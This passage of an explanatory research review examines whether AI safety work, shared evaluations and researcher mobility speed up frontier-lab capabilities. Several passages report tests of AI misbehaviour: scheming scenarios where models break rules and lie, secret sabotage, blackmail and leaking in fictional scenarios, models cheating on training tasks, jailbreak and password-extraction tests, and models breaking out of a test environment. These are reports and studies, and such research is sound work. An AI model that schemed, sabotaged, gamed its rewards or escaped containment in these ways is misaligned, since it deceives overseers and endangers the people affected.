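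| Resisting human-written jailbreaks, prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −31% |
| Not flattering the user | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −88% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. About half of the safety tests tracked capability closely. The choice of measure could matter more than the topic. For calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, one common measure had a 96 percent correlation with accuracy on a general knowledge test, while another had a 20 percent correlation.

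These correlations don't show that safety work makes models more capable. Ren and colleagues compared different models, whereas the effect of a safety method would show up in the same model before and after the method was applied. Larger models may do better on both kinds of test, and newer models may have had both more safety training and more computing power. In the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the study, one of the researchers agreed that the correlations aren't causal and depend on the choice of models.

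Improving a model's score on a safety benchmark that correlates with capability doesn't necessarily make the model more capable. InstructGPT's training roughly doubled how often it gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA, where scores correlate closely with capability across models. But in its plain form, the same kind of training lowered scores on several standard tests, including HellaSwag, which is part of Ren and colleagues' capability score.

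A low correlation doesn't rule out acceleration either. Making a model more resistant to jailbreaks may not improve its mathematics but may still let a company release it sooner. The correlations are more useful as a warning about incentives. If a safety team's target is to pass a test that any stronger model would pass, the team can meet the target by doing capability research.

### What later studies found

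The largest follow-up supports some of this. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to other tests with the same safety label. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relationship was strongly negative, so more capable models did worse. The main findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

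The two studies seem to conflict on bias, since Ren and colleagues found mostly weak correlations. The tests may explain much of this conflict. Both teams say that BBQ, a common bias benchmark, can measure reasoning instead. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The passage doesn't contain the answer, so a model can get this wrong through prejudice or poor reasoning. Desai and colleagues also found that tests graded by another AI model resembled each other more than tests of the same concept did, so some of the correlations may reflect how researchers built the tests.

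Results for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, are less stable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined how well models recognise harmless records of agents' actions as harmless. The correlation between this skill and general knowledge was 0.85 with nine models but 0.16 with 20. A measure that also credited spotting unsafe actions kept a correlation of 0.71. In fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information, models with more knowledge tended to behave worse.

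Results from other recent tests differ on whether more capable models are safer. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and a model's tendency to avoid dangerous actions. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, found that stronger models were generally safer. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which covers human rights, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had a capability score 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6's but an average safety score 0.09 lower.

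Greater capability sometimes improves safety scores and sometimes doesn't. To learn whether safety methods also make models more capable, researchers would need to compare two copies of a model that differ only in whether a safety method was applied. InstructGPT came fairly close to this, so it is better evidence on the question than any of the correlations.

### Which kinds of safety research carry over most?

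The record of rival labs developing RLHF together is unusually clear. Four other lines of work differ in how much they are likely to help capability and in how rivals get access to them. The benchmark studies don't directly measure how much safety work improves capability, so any ranking of these lines of work is partly a judgement.

Work on robustness against deliberate attacks has probably contributed least to capabilities. Jailbreak resistance was negatively correlated with capability in Ren and colleagues' study, and *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, reports that safety training made agents less vulnerable than greater capability alone would predict. But improving some other kinds of robustness means getting better at language or vision. Scores on tests built from tricky or slightly altered text mostly tracked capability, and on one collection of difficult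 photographs the correlation reached 98 percent.

A shared defence could still speed up the release of products that need it, such as agents that read customers' email. But many attacks and tests are already public, so rivals can build on much of the same work without a private exchange.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is harder to classify. Ren and colleagues left it out because it had no well-established benchmarks. It has occasionally influenced how researchers build models. For example, the designers of H3, a 2022 alternative to the standard transformer architecture, tested their ideas on a copying task based on behaviour that Anthropic's interpretability researchers had described. Anthropic had published that work, so it influenced H3 without a collaboration. H3 also didn't replace the transformer in frontier models.

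Safety methods may more commonly improve capabilities by improving training. Anthropic has monitored a model's internal activity on a large scale during reinforcement learning. If this monitoring shows that a model is cheating on its practice tasks, researchers can fix the tasks, and the model may then learn more useful skills. Rivals can learn from a published safety report that this kind of monitoring is possible, but they would gain more from the tools themselves, which the report doesn't provide.

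Supervising a model's reasoning steps improves its capabilities more directly. Suppose a model makes a mistake in the seventh of ten steps in a proof. A reward for the final answer shows only that something went wrong, while feedback on each step shows where. This feedback helps safety by letting people reward sound reasoning instead of a lucky answer, and it is also a good way to teach models mathematics. Ren and colleagues observe that researchers increasingly use "scalable oversight", which originally meant supervising AI systems that people can't fully check, to refer to this kind of feedback and to improving mathematical performance.

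In 2023, OpenAI released about 800,000 human labels of individual reasoning steps, which any rival could use. The later shift towards rewarding results that a program can check has probably made such labels less important for problems with clear answers, since the program doesn't need to judge each step. Step-by-step supervision may still matter where a program can't grade the result, for example in legal analysis or research planning.

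The carry-over to capabilities is probably largest for automated safety research, in which AI agents propose experiments, write and run the code, and analyse the results. An agent that can run fifty experiments on deception overnight can probably run fifty on training efficiency with different instructions. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* warns that safety work may get only a small computing budget once AI systems automate AI research, and urges researchers not to use it for goals that amount to making models more intelligent.

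Two labs could share the findings of such research without sharing the agents or the software that coordinates them. The formal agreements of 2026 don't provide for sharing either one. If labs did exchange the full systems, a rival's coding agents might add little, since each frontier lab already has strong ones. A better way to choose experiments or catch false results could add much more, and would help capability researchers immediately.

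## Do shared evaluations help labs build stronger models?

Labs that keep their training methods secret may still test each other's models. A shared test can pass on scores, test items, elicitation methods, grading code, and access to the rival's model.

| What passes | How it could raise capability | What limits the gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores | Reveal a model's weaknesses and how far ahead or behind a rival is | A score alone doesn't explain why a model failed |
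| Test items | Give a lab something to train on | Training on a few hundred items may raise the score and little else |
| Elicitation methods | Get more out of a model that already exists | Some methods work on only one company's models |
| Grading code | Provides rewards for reinforcement learning | Models learn to exploit a grader's mistakes |
| Access to a rival's model | Provides outputs to learn from, including by distillation | Anyone can buy access to a released model |

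The code that grades a shared evaluation may help labs build stronger models more than it appears to. Much current training rewards a model when a program confirms its answer, so a set of tasks with a reliable grader can also serve as training material. For example, a test of whether an agent lies about finishing a programming job needs a programming job and a way to check whether the agent finished it.

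In late 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had asked the start-up Cognition to run their unreleased models through its private programming test. Cognition gave the labs scores and described specific weaknesses, such as trouble with questions about long texts. According to The Information, feedback from private tests lets companies develop their products more quickly. But Cognition was testing programming skill, and a safety test helps in the same way only if the fault it finds also makes the model less useful.

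### The cross-tests of 2025

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards that operate outside the model and would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) reported results in four areas:

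- **Conflicting instructions.** Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores on a test of keeping a password secret from users who tried to extract it.
- **Jailbreaks.** OpenAI asked 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations each. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but after checking by hand, OpenAI put most of the difference down to errors by its automatic grader.
- **False answers.** Without web access, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of factual questions. When asked about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but also more false ones.
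- **Scheming.** OpenAI ran 13 scenarios 100 times each to see whether models would break rules and lie about it. The two companies' models did about equally well overall.

A summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describes tests that relied heavily on automated investigators. One ran 50 investigations of each model, each about 100 turns long. Anthropic found o3 better aligned than Claude Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than the Claude models to help simulated users with tasks such as making drugs or biological weapons. In a test of secret sabotage, Claude models succeeded more often, mainly because they were better agents in general. That result also gave both companies some evidence of who was ahead on long tasks.

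Neither company seems to have learned much that would speed up its capability research. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched its own existing research priorities. It launched GPT-5 in early August, so tests from June and July can't have contributed much to that model. Anthropic learned that its models declined many questions they might have answered, which is a commercial weakness. But it could have measured this itself with SimpleQA, a public benchmark that OpenAI used.

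The most useful finding for capabilities may have been a flaw in OpenAI's own grader. It tended to mark tactful refusals as failures, especially with Claude models, which may phrase their refusals differently. Testing an unfamiliar model can expose such flaws, and a more accurate grader also provides better rewards in training.

Each lab also saw what the other thought worth testing. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic's argument that no single team could explore every productive idea for a test. OpenAI singled out Anthropic's scenarios on whistleblowing, bizarre behaviour, and spirituality and gratitude as useful additions. None of these scenarios has an obvious use in making models more capable.

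The companies treat access to their models as commercially valuable. Anthropic later cut off OpenAI's other access to Claude, saying OpenAI had broken terms that bar using it to build competing products. Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI said the cutoff was unrelated to the tests.

Labs don't seem to have held a second joint round, but they have kept testing rivals' models. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes tests, designed with the evaluator Apollo Research, that found problems in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on at least 14 models from six companies, including xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Labs can run tests like these without a formal exchange, so an exchange mainly adds relaxed safeguards, possible access to unreleased models, and conversations about how to run the tests.

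### Elicitation as a spillover

Those conversations could pass on elicitation methods. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model had to act as a maths tutor and guide a student without giving away the answer. OpenAI's models can take instructions in a separate "developer message", and using one raised GPT-4.1's score to above 0.75 and o3's to above 0.98. OpenAI left this out of the main comparison because Claude models had no equivalent.

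Anthropic knew less about how to get the best from OpenAI's models. It mostly used text-based tools that didn't follow OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have put the reasoning models at a disadvantage. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic also left out o3-pro because the model didn't work with the interface Anthropic's tools supported best. For a fairer comparison, each company would have to explain to the other how to run its models well.

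Much of that advice wouldn't help other labs, since OpenAI's developer message doesn't apply to a rival's model. Other methods, such as software that lets an agent keep notes, check its work and try again, carry over easily and work immediately, without new training. With them, a lab that uses its models to write code and run experiments would get more research out of the same models.

ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether models can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments, shows how much a test's setup can affect scores. In November 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation verified a score of 100 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3 percent, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 79 percent. The adapted setup alone added about 30 points and changed which company seemed to be ahead.

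If Anthropic learned how the adapted setup worked, its own model might do better too. But a method like this is hard to keep secret, because outside developers try many variations on any released model. Shared elicitation probably saves the most time when labs test unreleased models together, before outsiders can experiment with them.

### Do public tests drive progress?

A difficult public test gives every lab the same target, even without an agreement between them. FrontierMath is the best-known case of a lab having special access to such a test. Epoch AI introduced this collection of hard, original mathematics problems in November 2024, when the best models solved less than 2 percent of them. In December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25 percent.

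Many of the mathematicians who wrote the benchmark's problems didn't know that OpenAI had paid for it. OpenAI owned 300 problems and could see the solutions to all but 50, which were held back. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. A lab that keeps such a promise can still use the problems to choose between versions of a model or decide what other training data to buy. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this.

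When Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10 percent of the problems. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI's higher score might have come from a better setup, more computing power or a different selection of problems. The gap therefore doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the test.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve all its environments and frontier models scored under 1 percent. Scores reached 100 percent eight months later. The test may have contributed by drawing researchers' attention to a weakness, but we can't tell from the rise alone. OpenAI released much stronger models in the meantime, and they would probably have scored higher even if nobody had published the test. Benchmark designers also look for tasks that current models fail, so scores usually start with a lot of room to rise.

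Scores on tasks with many steps can also rise suddenly even when a model improves steadily. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 79 percent of the time finishes 0.9 percent of such tasks. At 95 percent per step it finishes 36 percent, and at 99 percent it finishes 82 percent.

To find out whether a public test drove progress, researchers could compare scores on it with scores on a private test of the same skill. If labs had trained narrowly for the public test, scores on it would rise faster. The gap between open-weight and closed models is larger on private benchmarks than on public ones, which suggests that some developers do train this way. Such training raises scores more than it raises capability.

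A public test could also lead labs to work on a whole type of skill, which would improve models' results on private tests of that skill too. But some of that effort would be moved from other skills. Overall progress would speed up only if the test revealed a more valuable problem than the one researchers were already working on, or led companies to spend more.

### Why evaluators publish tests or keep them private

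The main reason to keep test items private is that models may otherwise learn the answers. Anthropic's *Evaluating AI systems* makes this point about MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, and compares the problem to students seeing the questions before an exam. Withholding the items also prevents labs from using them as a training target.

Publishing evaluations lets other researchers find errors, such as the grading mistakes in OpenAI's jailbreak test, and test models without a company's permission. Anthropic released materials from its side of the cross-tests partly so that people outside such partnerships could use them. Any rival could also get them, so a later private exchange of the same materials would add nothing.

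Some evaluators accept that publishing may speed up capabilities. Christiano, who worked on RLHF, later founded the Alignment Research Center, where the evaluation group METR began. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he argued that telling people what AI systems can do reduces risk even if it attracts more investment. If people underestimate existing models, capabilities may jump when somebody works out how to use them. Earlier publicity would make progress more gradual and give society more warning.

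Evaluators can also choose what to share. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the auditing institute AVERI tested Google's Gemini in August 2026 on questions that Google never saw and so couldn't train on. AVERI graded the answers itself and published no safety score, so Google's rivals didn't learn how Gemini did. But Google received a confidential report, which may have helped it find weaknesses.

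An evaluator that works with several labs can carry know-how between them without meaning to. METR has tested models in partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic, and companies including xAI have given it access to their models. If METR learns a better way to run agents while testing one company's model, it will want to use that method on the next company's model. Each company may then see its model perform better than it did in the company's own tests.

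### When knowing a rival's position makes a race worse

Evaluations also show labs where they stand. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman show that this knowledge can make a race more dangerous. Each team in their model has a random level of capability and chooses how much safety work to do. Safety work slows a team down, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level, from 0 to 1, is the chance that its AI causes no disaster.

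Suppose two teams each consider losing as bad as a disaster. If both know that one is ahead by 0.1, the leader sets its safety level at only 0.1, because at any higher level the follower could win by doing no safety work. The probability of disaster is then 90 percent, compared with 40 percent when the lead is 0.6.

The next table gives the average probability of disaster in this two-team version, depending on how widely capabilities can vary.

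| What each team knows | Capability between 0 and 1 | Capability between 0 and 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither team's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 33% |
| Both teams' | 67% | 42% |

Real labs already know roughly how capable their own models are, so shared evaluations would move them from the second row to the third. That doesn't change the average risk in the first column, but it raises it from 33 to 42 percent in the second, because teams that find they are close cut back on safety, while a leader more than 1 ahead is already as safe as it can be. So learning about a rival does less harm in this example than the table's full range suggests. It does the most harm when the labs turn out to be nearly level.

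### When monitoring helps labs hold back

The teams in that model each make one decision and can't react to each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms observe each other over time. Each develops at full speed until it stops for good, and a disaster can happen only while at least one firm is still developing. Once the technology is dangerous enough, each firm would prefer to stop if the other did.

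If firms see each other's decisions immediately, neither goes past a certain danger point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. If there is a delay, a firm that stops first loses ground while its rival continues, and the danger continues as well. Racing until disaster becomes one possible equilibrium if the delay is long enough, but if it is short enough, firms continue past the danger point only briefly on average.

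In an example where a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate $\alpha$, its rival's progress lowers them at rate $\beta$, the danger is $\lambda$ and the discount rate is $r$, endless racing can sustain itself if the average delay in detecting a stop is longer than

$$\frac{\lambda-\alpha+\beta}{r\alpha}$$

Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative values are $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.25$, $\lambda = 1$ and $r = 0.1$. If these are yearly rates, the limit is 15 years. If the danger were only just above 0.5, the limit would be about five years. Firms that trust each other to respond sensibly could therefore manage with quite poor monitoring.

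Monitoring matters much more when firms distrust each other. Suppose, with the same values, that each firm sees only about an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive, the firms may either stop together or race forever. If it takes between roughly seven months and 2.3 years, they always race, because the news is fast enough to make waiting for the rival's confirmed stop tempting but too slow for either firm to risk stopping first. Below seven months, stopping first can be worthwhile, and with instant news the chance that two sensible firms never stop is at most about 30 percent. If each firm puts the chance that its rival would stop above about 12 percent, faster news never does this kind of harm.

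### Models that rivals can't see

A lab can also race in secret by delaying the release of its strongest models. Fudenberg and Koh examine this in the pacing model from their other 2026 paper, assuming that rivals see an AI model only after a fixed deployment lag $L$. A lab that secretly races at speed 1 instead of pacing at speed $g$ gets ahead by $(1-g)L$ before its rival can respond.

The next table shows how long the lag can be before this temptation makes joint pacing impossible. It uses invented yearly rates of $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.25$, $r = 0.3$ and $g = 0.6$, and assumes that the danger is constant whenever released capability is above the safety threshold.

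| Danger per year above the threshold | Longest lag that allows pacing |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.10 | Pacing is impossible |
| 0.11 | 8 months |
| 0.12 | 17 months |
| 0.15 | About 4 years |
| 0.20 or more | Any lag |

Secrecy matters most when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. When the danger is very high, a firm won't race even if nobody would notice for years. This assumes that firms judge the danger correctly, but real labs may disagree about it.

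The model also assumes that a hidden system creates no danger or profit until its release. The OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 show that unreleased systems can cause harm. Labs can also profit from systems before release by using them for research, which would make secret racing more tempting than the table suggests.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator working inside the labs, such as METR, could shorten the lag by reporting on internal progress. The evaluator could do this without sharing test items, grading code or elicitation methods, so it need not make any lab's models stronger.

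Whether such information slows labs down depends largely on what they can do with it. A lab that learns only that it is two points behind on a benchmark has a reason to hurry, while a lab that learns its rival has kept its largest training run within an agreed limit has a reason to keep to the limit too. Information about a rival's restraint is useful only if the labs have a limit to check, or at least expect each other to respond to restraint. The White House Accord sets no limit on speed, so for now its signatories can use evaluations to see who is ahead but have no agreed pace to check against.

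## How much know-how moves when researchers change labs?

A test report contains little about how a lab trained its model. The people who trained it know far more, and many of them later join rival labs.

### What a paper leaves out

Some of what researchers know is tacit knowledge, which they use in their work but have never written down, often because they couldn't fully put it into words. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. None succeeded using published papers alone, and every lab that did succeed had been in contact with people who had already built one.

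A paper on training a language model may describe the final method and leave out the attempts that failed. Suppose a lab wants to copy a published method and sees eight plausible ways to set it up, each taking a week to test. A new hire who remembers that six of them don't work saves the lab up to six weeks. This knowledge is unwritten but easy to pass on, perhaps in one conversation. Other knowledge is closer to a skill, such as noticing early that a training run is going wrong. A lab benefits from that skill mostly while the person who has it works there.

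### Lending staff and losing them

Labs could exchange staff on purpose, for example through secondments, in which one lab lends a researcher to another for a fixed period. They can also run joint fellowships or contribute to shared training programmes. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, has mentors from several frontier labs. In a planned exchange, the sending lab has a say in who goes and what they work on.

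A lab has no such say when a competitor poaches its staff, and poaching is far more common. OpenAI says 400 people have left Apple to join it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). Frontier labs haven't announced lending one another staff on anything close to that scale. The best evidence on how much know-how people carry therefore comes from ordinary job changes, mostly in older industries.

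### What a new hire brings

In *Recruiting for Ideas*, Singh and Agrawal (2010) measured how much more a firm uses an inventor's earlier ideas after hiring that inventor. They took 3,976 US patents from the 1980s whose inventors later changed firms, and counted how often the new employer's patents cited these earlier patents before and after the move. They matched each earlier patent with a similar one whose inventor did not move, in case the new employer was becoming more interested in the field anyway.

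The new employer's citations of the recruit's earlier work rose by about 202 percent, so it used those ideas roughly three times as much as before. A simpler comparison using only the years after the move would have put the increase at 484 percent, which is too high because firms tend to hire people whose work they already use. AI labs probably do the same, so some of what a star recruit seems to bring may already have been in use there.

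Almost half of the increase came from recruits building on their own earlier inventions. Inventors at the new firm who had never worked with the recruits accounted for only about a third. The recruits' own share stayed high for years, although Singh and Agrawal had expected it to shrink as colleagues learned from them.

If AI labs are similar, much of what a lab gains from a hire depends on that person staying and continuing to do the work. But researchers at an AI company often share training code, so if a recruit adds a better way of filtering data, every later training run can benefit, even if nobody else understands why it works. Patent citations also miss small tricks that nobody patents. The study can't fully rule out that firms hired people because they already planned to enter those people's fields, although a version with closer matching found no rise in citations just before the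 move.

New arrivals can also change what other people work on. In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) studied 26 chemists who moved to the United States after the Nazi government dismissed Jewish academics. They compared 60 technology classes in which the émigrés held patents with 106 in which only other German chemists did. After 1933, patenting by US inventors rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' classes relative to the others.

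Antisemitism kept some émigrés out of the most promising fields in America, which could make this figure too low. Moser and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, an increase of 71 percent, based on the fields in which the dismissed chemists worked before 1933, when none of them could have chosen a field for its prospects in America. The estimates shrink after allowing for trends already under way in each class.

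Most of the rise came from newcomers to those classes, the majority of whom had never patented in any of the 166. The émigrés' own 157 patents were far too few to explain it, and inventors already active in those classes didn't become more productive.

This is good evidence that a few people can redirect a field, but the chemists brought expertise from what had been the world's leading chemical industry, and they stayed. Frontier labs work on much the same problems and are probably only months apart, so a researcher who moves between them brings less that is new. The chemists' influence was also slow. Their American co-inventors became much more active, but mainly after 1940, and most AI know-how would be useless after a delay that long.

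### When the law makes leaving harder

Some of the clearest evidence on mobility comes from changes in the law on non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to join a competitor for some time after they leave. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008) studies one such change. Michigan had banned non-competes since 1905, but in 1985 its legislature passed an antitrust reform that repealed the statute containing the ban, apparently without anyone noticing that the ban was in it.

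The study followed 98,468 inventors in Michigan and in other states that didn't enforce non-competes. Outside the car industry, Michigan inventors' rate of changing employers fell by 19.8 percent relative to the other states. It fell further for inventors who specialised in a narrow technical field, probably because the only firms that wanted their skills were competitors. Researchers who specialise in training very large models are in a similar position, so non-competes would probably restrict them more than they would restrict most programmers.

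The same lawyer said Michigan employers later grew less fond of non-competes, because the agreements protected them from losing staff to rivals but also made it harder to hire staff from those rivals.

Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei's *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (2023) measures the effect of non-compete laws on innovation, which the Michigan study doesn't. It uses every change in US states' non-compete law between 1991 and 2014. When a state made non-competes easier to enforce, the number of patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, fell by 16 to 18 percent on average. The effect grew over time and lasted at least ten years. Reinmuth and Rockall's *Innovation through Labor Mobility* (2024) finds a 13 percent fall in patenting.

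Firms in these states spent more on research, presumably because they were less afraid of losing the people who did it, but produced fewer patents. Johnson and colleagues found signs that a loss of shared knowledge was partly responsible. Patents that drew on other firms' work fell twice as much as those that didn't, and patenting fell most in the technologies where inventors' mobility fell most.

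In the 1988 model of joint research, lowering an already small spillover rate β likewise makes firms do more research but make less progress. So the non-compete results fit an economy where spillovers are low enough that more of them would speed up progress. But the results don't show what β is, because non-competes also discourage start-ups and keep people in jobs that don't suit them.

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, does not enforce non-competes, so researchers can already move freely between labs there. In Britain, by contrast, Google DeepMind has reportedly held some staff to non-competes of up to a year. Most of whatever speed the American labs gain from free movement has therefore come without any safety agreement.

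### The no-poaching pacts

Some of Silicon Valley's largest companies once tried to get around California's rule by agreeing not to recruit from each other. *Justice Department Requires Six High Tech Companies...* (2010) describes five such agreements from 2005 to 2007. Apple had agreements with Google, Adobe and Pixar, and Google had one with Intel. Google also promised not to approach Intuit's staff. The agreements banned "cold calling", or contacting people who hadn't applied for a job. They covered every employee and had no end date. To settle the case, the six companies accepted a five-year ban on any agreement that stopped them from competing for staff.

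Gibson (2024), in *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley*, compared salaries at these companies and others before and after the investigation and found that the pacts had lowered pay by 5.6 percent. The Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction* puts the loss at about $28,000 per worker over five years, or at least $3.1 billion in total. Employees sued, and the companies paid $435 million in damages, about a seventh of that total.

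Senior executives enforced the pacts themselves. Gibson quotes an exchange in which Steve Jobs of Apple complained to Eric Schmidt of Google that a Google recruiter had approached an Apple employee. Schmidt apologised and promised that the recruiter would be "terminated within the hour", and Jobs replied with a smiley.

Each company evidently cared more about keeping its own staff than about hiring its partner's. But that preference is only a rough measure of what the staff's know-how was worth, because the pacts also saved the companies billions in pay. The companies might have wanted the pacts even if departing staff took no secrets with them.

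Ferrés, Kankanhalli and Muthukrishnan (2022), in *Anti-Poaching Agreements, Corporate Hiring, and Innovation*, found that companies with anti-poaching agreements innovated more than comparable firms while the agreements lasted, and that their innovation declined afterward. Muthukrishnan explains that companies invested much more in research when they expected to keep their key people, and that this outweighed the knowledge they would have gained from outsiders.

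That seems to contradict the research on non-competes, where investment also rose but innovation fell. One possible reason is that the pacts closed off only a few sources of staff. Apple couldn't approach people at Google, but it could still recruit from thousands of smaller firms, and the colluding companies advertised more jobs than comparable firms did. A state's non-compete law, however, affects hiring from every firm in the state. The study of the pacts also covers only a few companies, and one of them, Apple, launched the iPhone during this period, which makes it hard to find a comparable firm. The non-compete results seem more reliable because they draw on many changes in law over more than two decades.

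### Who has moved between AI labs

The most consequential move of AI researchers so far was probably the founding of Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei had led research at OpenAI, and several people who left with him had worked on GPT-3. In April 2022 Anthropic published research on its own assistant trained with RLHF, about a month after OpenAI described InstructGPT. The basic method was public and Anthropic had raised a lot of money, so its founders' experience doesn't fully explain this speed. But very few new companies had staff who had already trained a model as large as GPT-3.

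The founders left partly because of disagreements about safety, and they started another frontier lab. In Gan's model, adding a fourth lab to the race makes the other three go faster. If that is even roughly right, a departure that creates a new competitor can matter much more than the know-how that passes between existing labs.

In 2025, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. That June, Meta announced a new superintelligence lab and named 11 recruits, seven of them from OpenAI, but it released no new flagship language model for the rest of the year. Recruits need time to rebuild what they had at their old lab, some of which may depend on tools and colleagues they left behind.

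Poaching also takes a worker away from the old lab. If the leading lab loses its best expert on reinforcement learning to the lab in fifth place, the follower speeds up, but the frontier may slow down for a while. Joint research doesn't cause this loss, since both labs keep their people.

In January 2026, two co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by former OpenAI staff, returned to OpenAI. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that, in lawyers' view, companies are suing over trade secrets more often because competition for engineers is fierce and AI technology lacks other legal protection.

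Few figures exist on staff moves between particular labs. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. These ratios don't show how many people moved, and they may have changed since. But they suggest that Anthropic was learning far more from its rivals' former staff than its rivals were learning from Anthropic's.

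### What the trade-secret suits have stopped

xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that employees who left for OpenAI had taken confidential information with them, including source code. The judge, Rita Lin, dismissed the case for the first time in February 2026. xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports. But according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026), it hadn't alleged any facts showing that OpenAI encouraged theft or that the new hires used stolen secrets in their jobs.

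xAI's second attempt concerned a presentation that Xuechen Li, one of its senior engineers, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI claimed that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and post-training (the training that follows a model's initial text prediction), which Li understood well. Lin dismissed this version on 15 June and barred xAI from trying again, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). She wrote that companies would otherwise risk a lawsuit whenever they asked candidates about past work. OpenAI said that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. xAI's separate suit against Li, who denies wrongdoing, was still open in June.

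Even a stronger case might have failed later. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a law firm's commentary, asks how xAI could have proved that OpenAI used a stolen secret. A finished model consists of billions of numbers, and usually no one can tell from them whether its developers used a particular training trick. Lawsuits may discourage people from copying files, but they do little to stop researchers from using what they remember.

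Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, accusing it of recruiting Apple's staff and extracting what they knew. OpenAI countersued on 27 November, and the dispute is still going on. Apple denies the counterclaims and says OpenAI is already under an order to stop using Apple's confidential information, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026).

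The dispute concerns personal devices, so it isn't evidence about AI models. One of OpenAI's allegations is that an Apple employee joined OpenAI for six months and then returned to Apple with confidential details of a new device and future hardware plans. A researcher on a six-month secondment would also go home knowing a good deal about the host's work, though both companies would have planned the stay.

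### What safety researchers know

How much a safety researcher could tell a rival about capabilities depends on what the job requires them to see. The next table gives a rough judgement for typical roles, but labs differ in how much access they allow.

| Role | What the work usually requires | What a rival could learn about building stronger models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training models to behave well | Training code, data and records of failed runs | A great deal, since this is also how labs make models useful |
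| Monitoring reinforcement learning | The practice tasks, the rewards and how models exploit them | A lot about which tasks work and how to fix bad ones |
| Interpretability | The model's weights and internal activity | Details of the model's design, but less about its training |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Early models and elicitation tools | How to get more out of existing models |
| Security | The layout of research computers and access controls | Little about training, but something about the scale of the lab's computing |
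| Policy and standards | Test results and release plans | Almost nothing technical, but a fair idea of the lab's pace |

Some of the best-known people in safety have been in the first row. Jan Leike, who helped lead the InstructGPT team, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2024 to continue working on alignment. John Schulman, who had helped lead OpenAI's post-training, followed that August, saying he wanted to focus more on alignment. Few people knew more than these two about how OpenAI had turned a raw language model into a popular assistant. Neither case shows that Anthropic used OpenAI's secrets.

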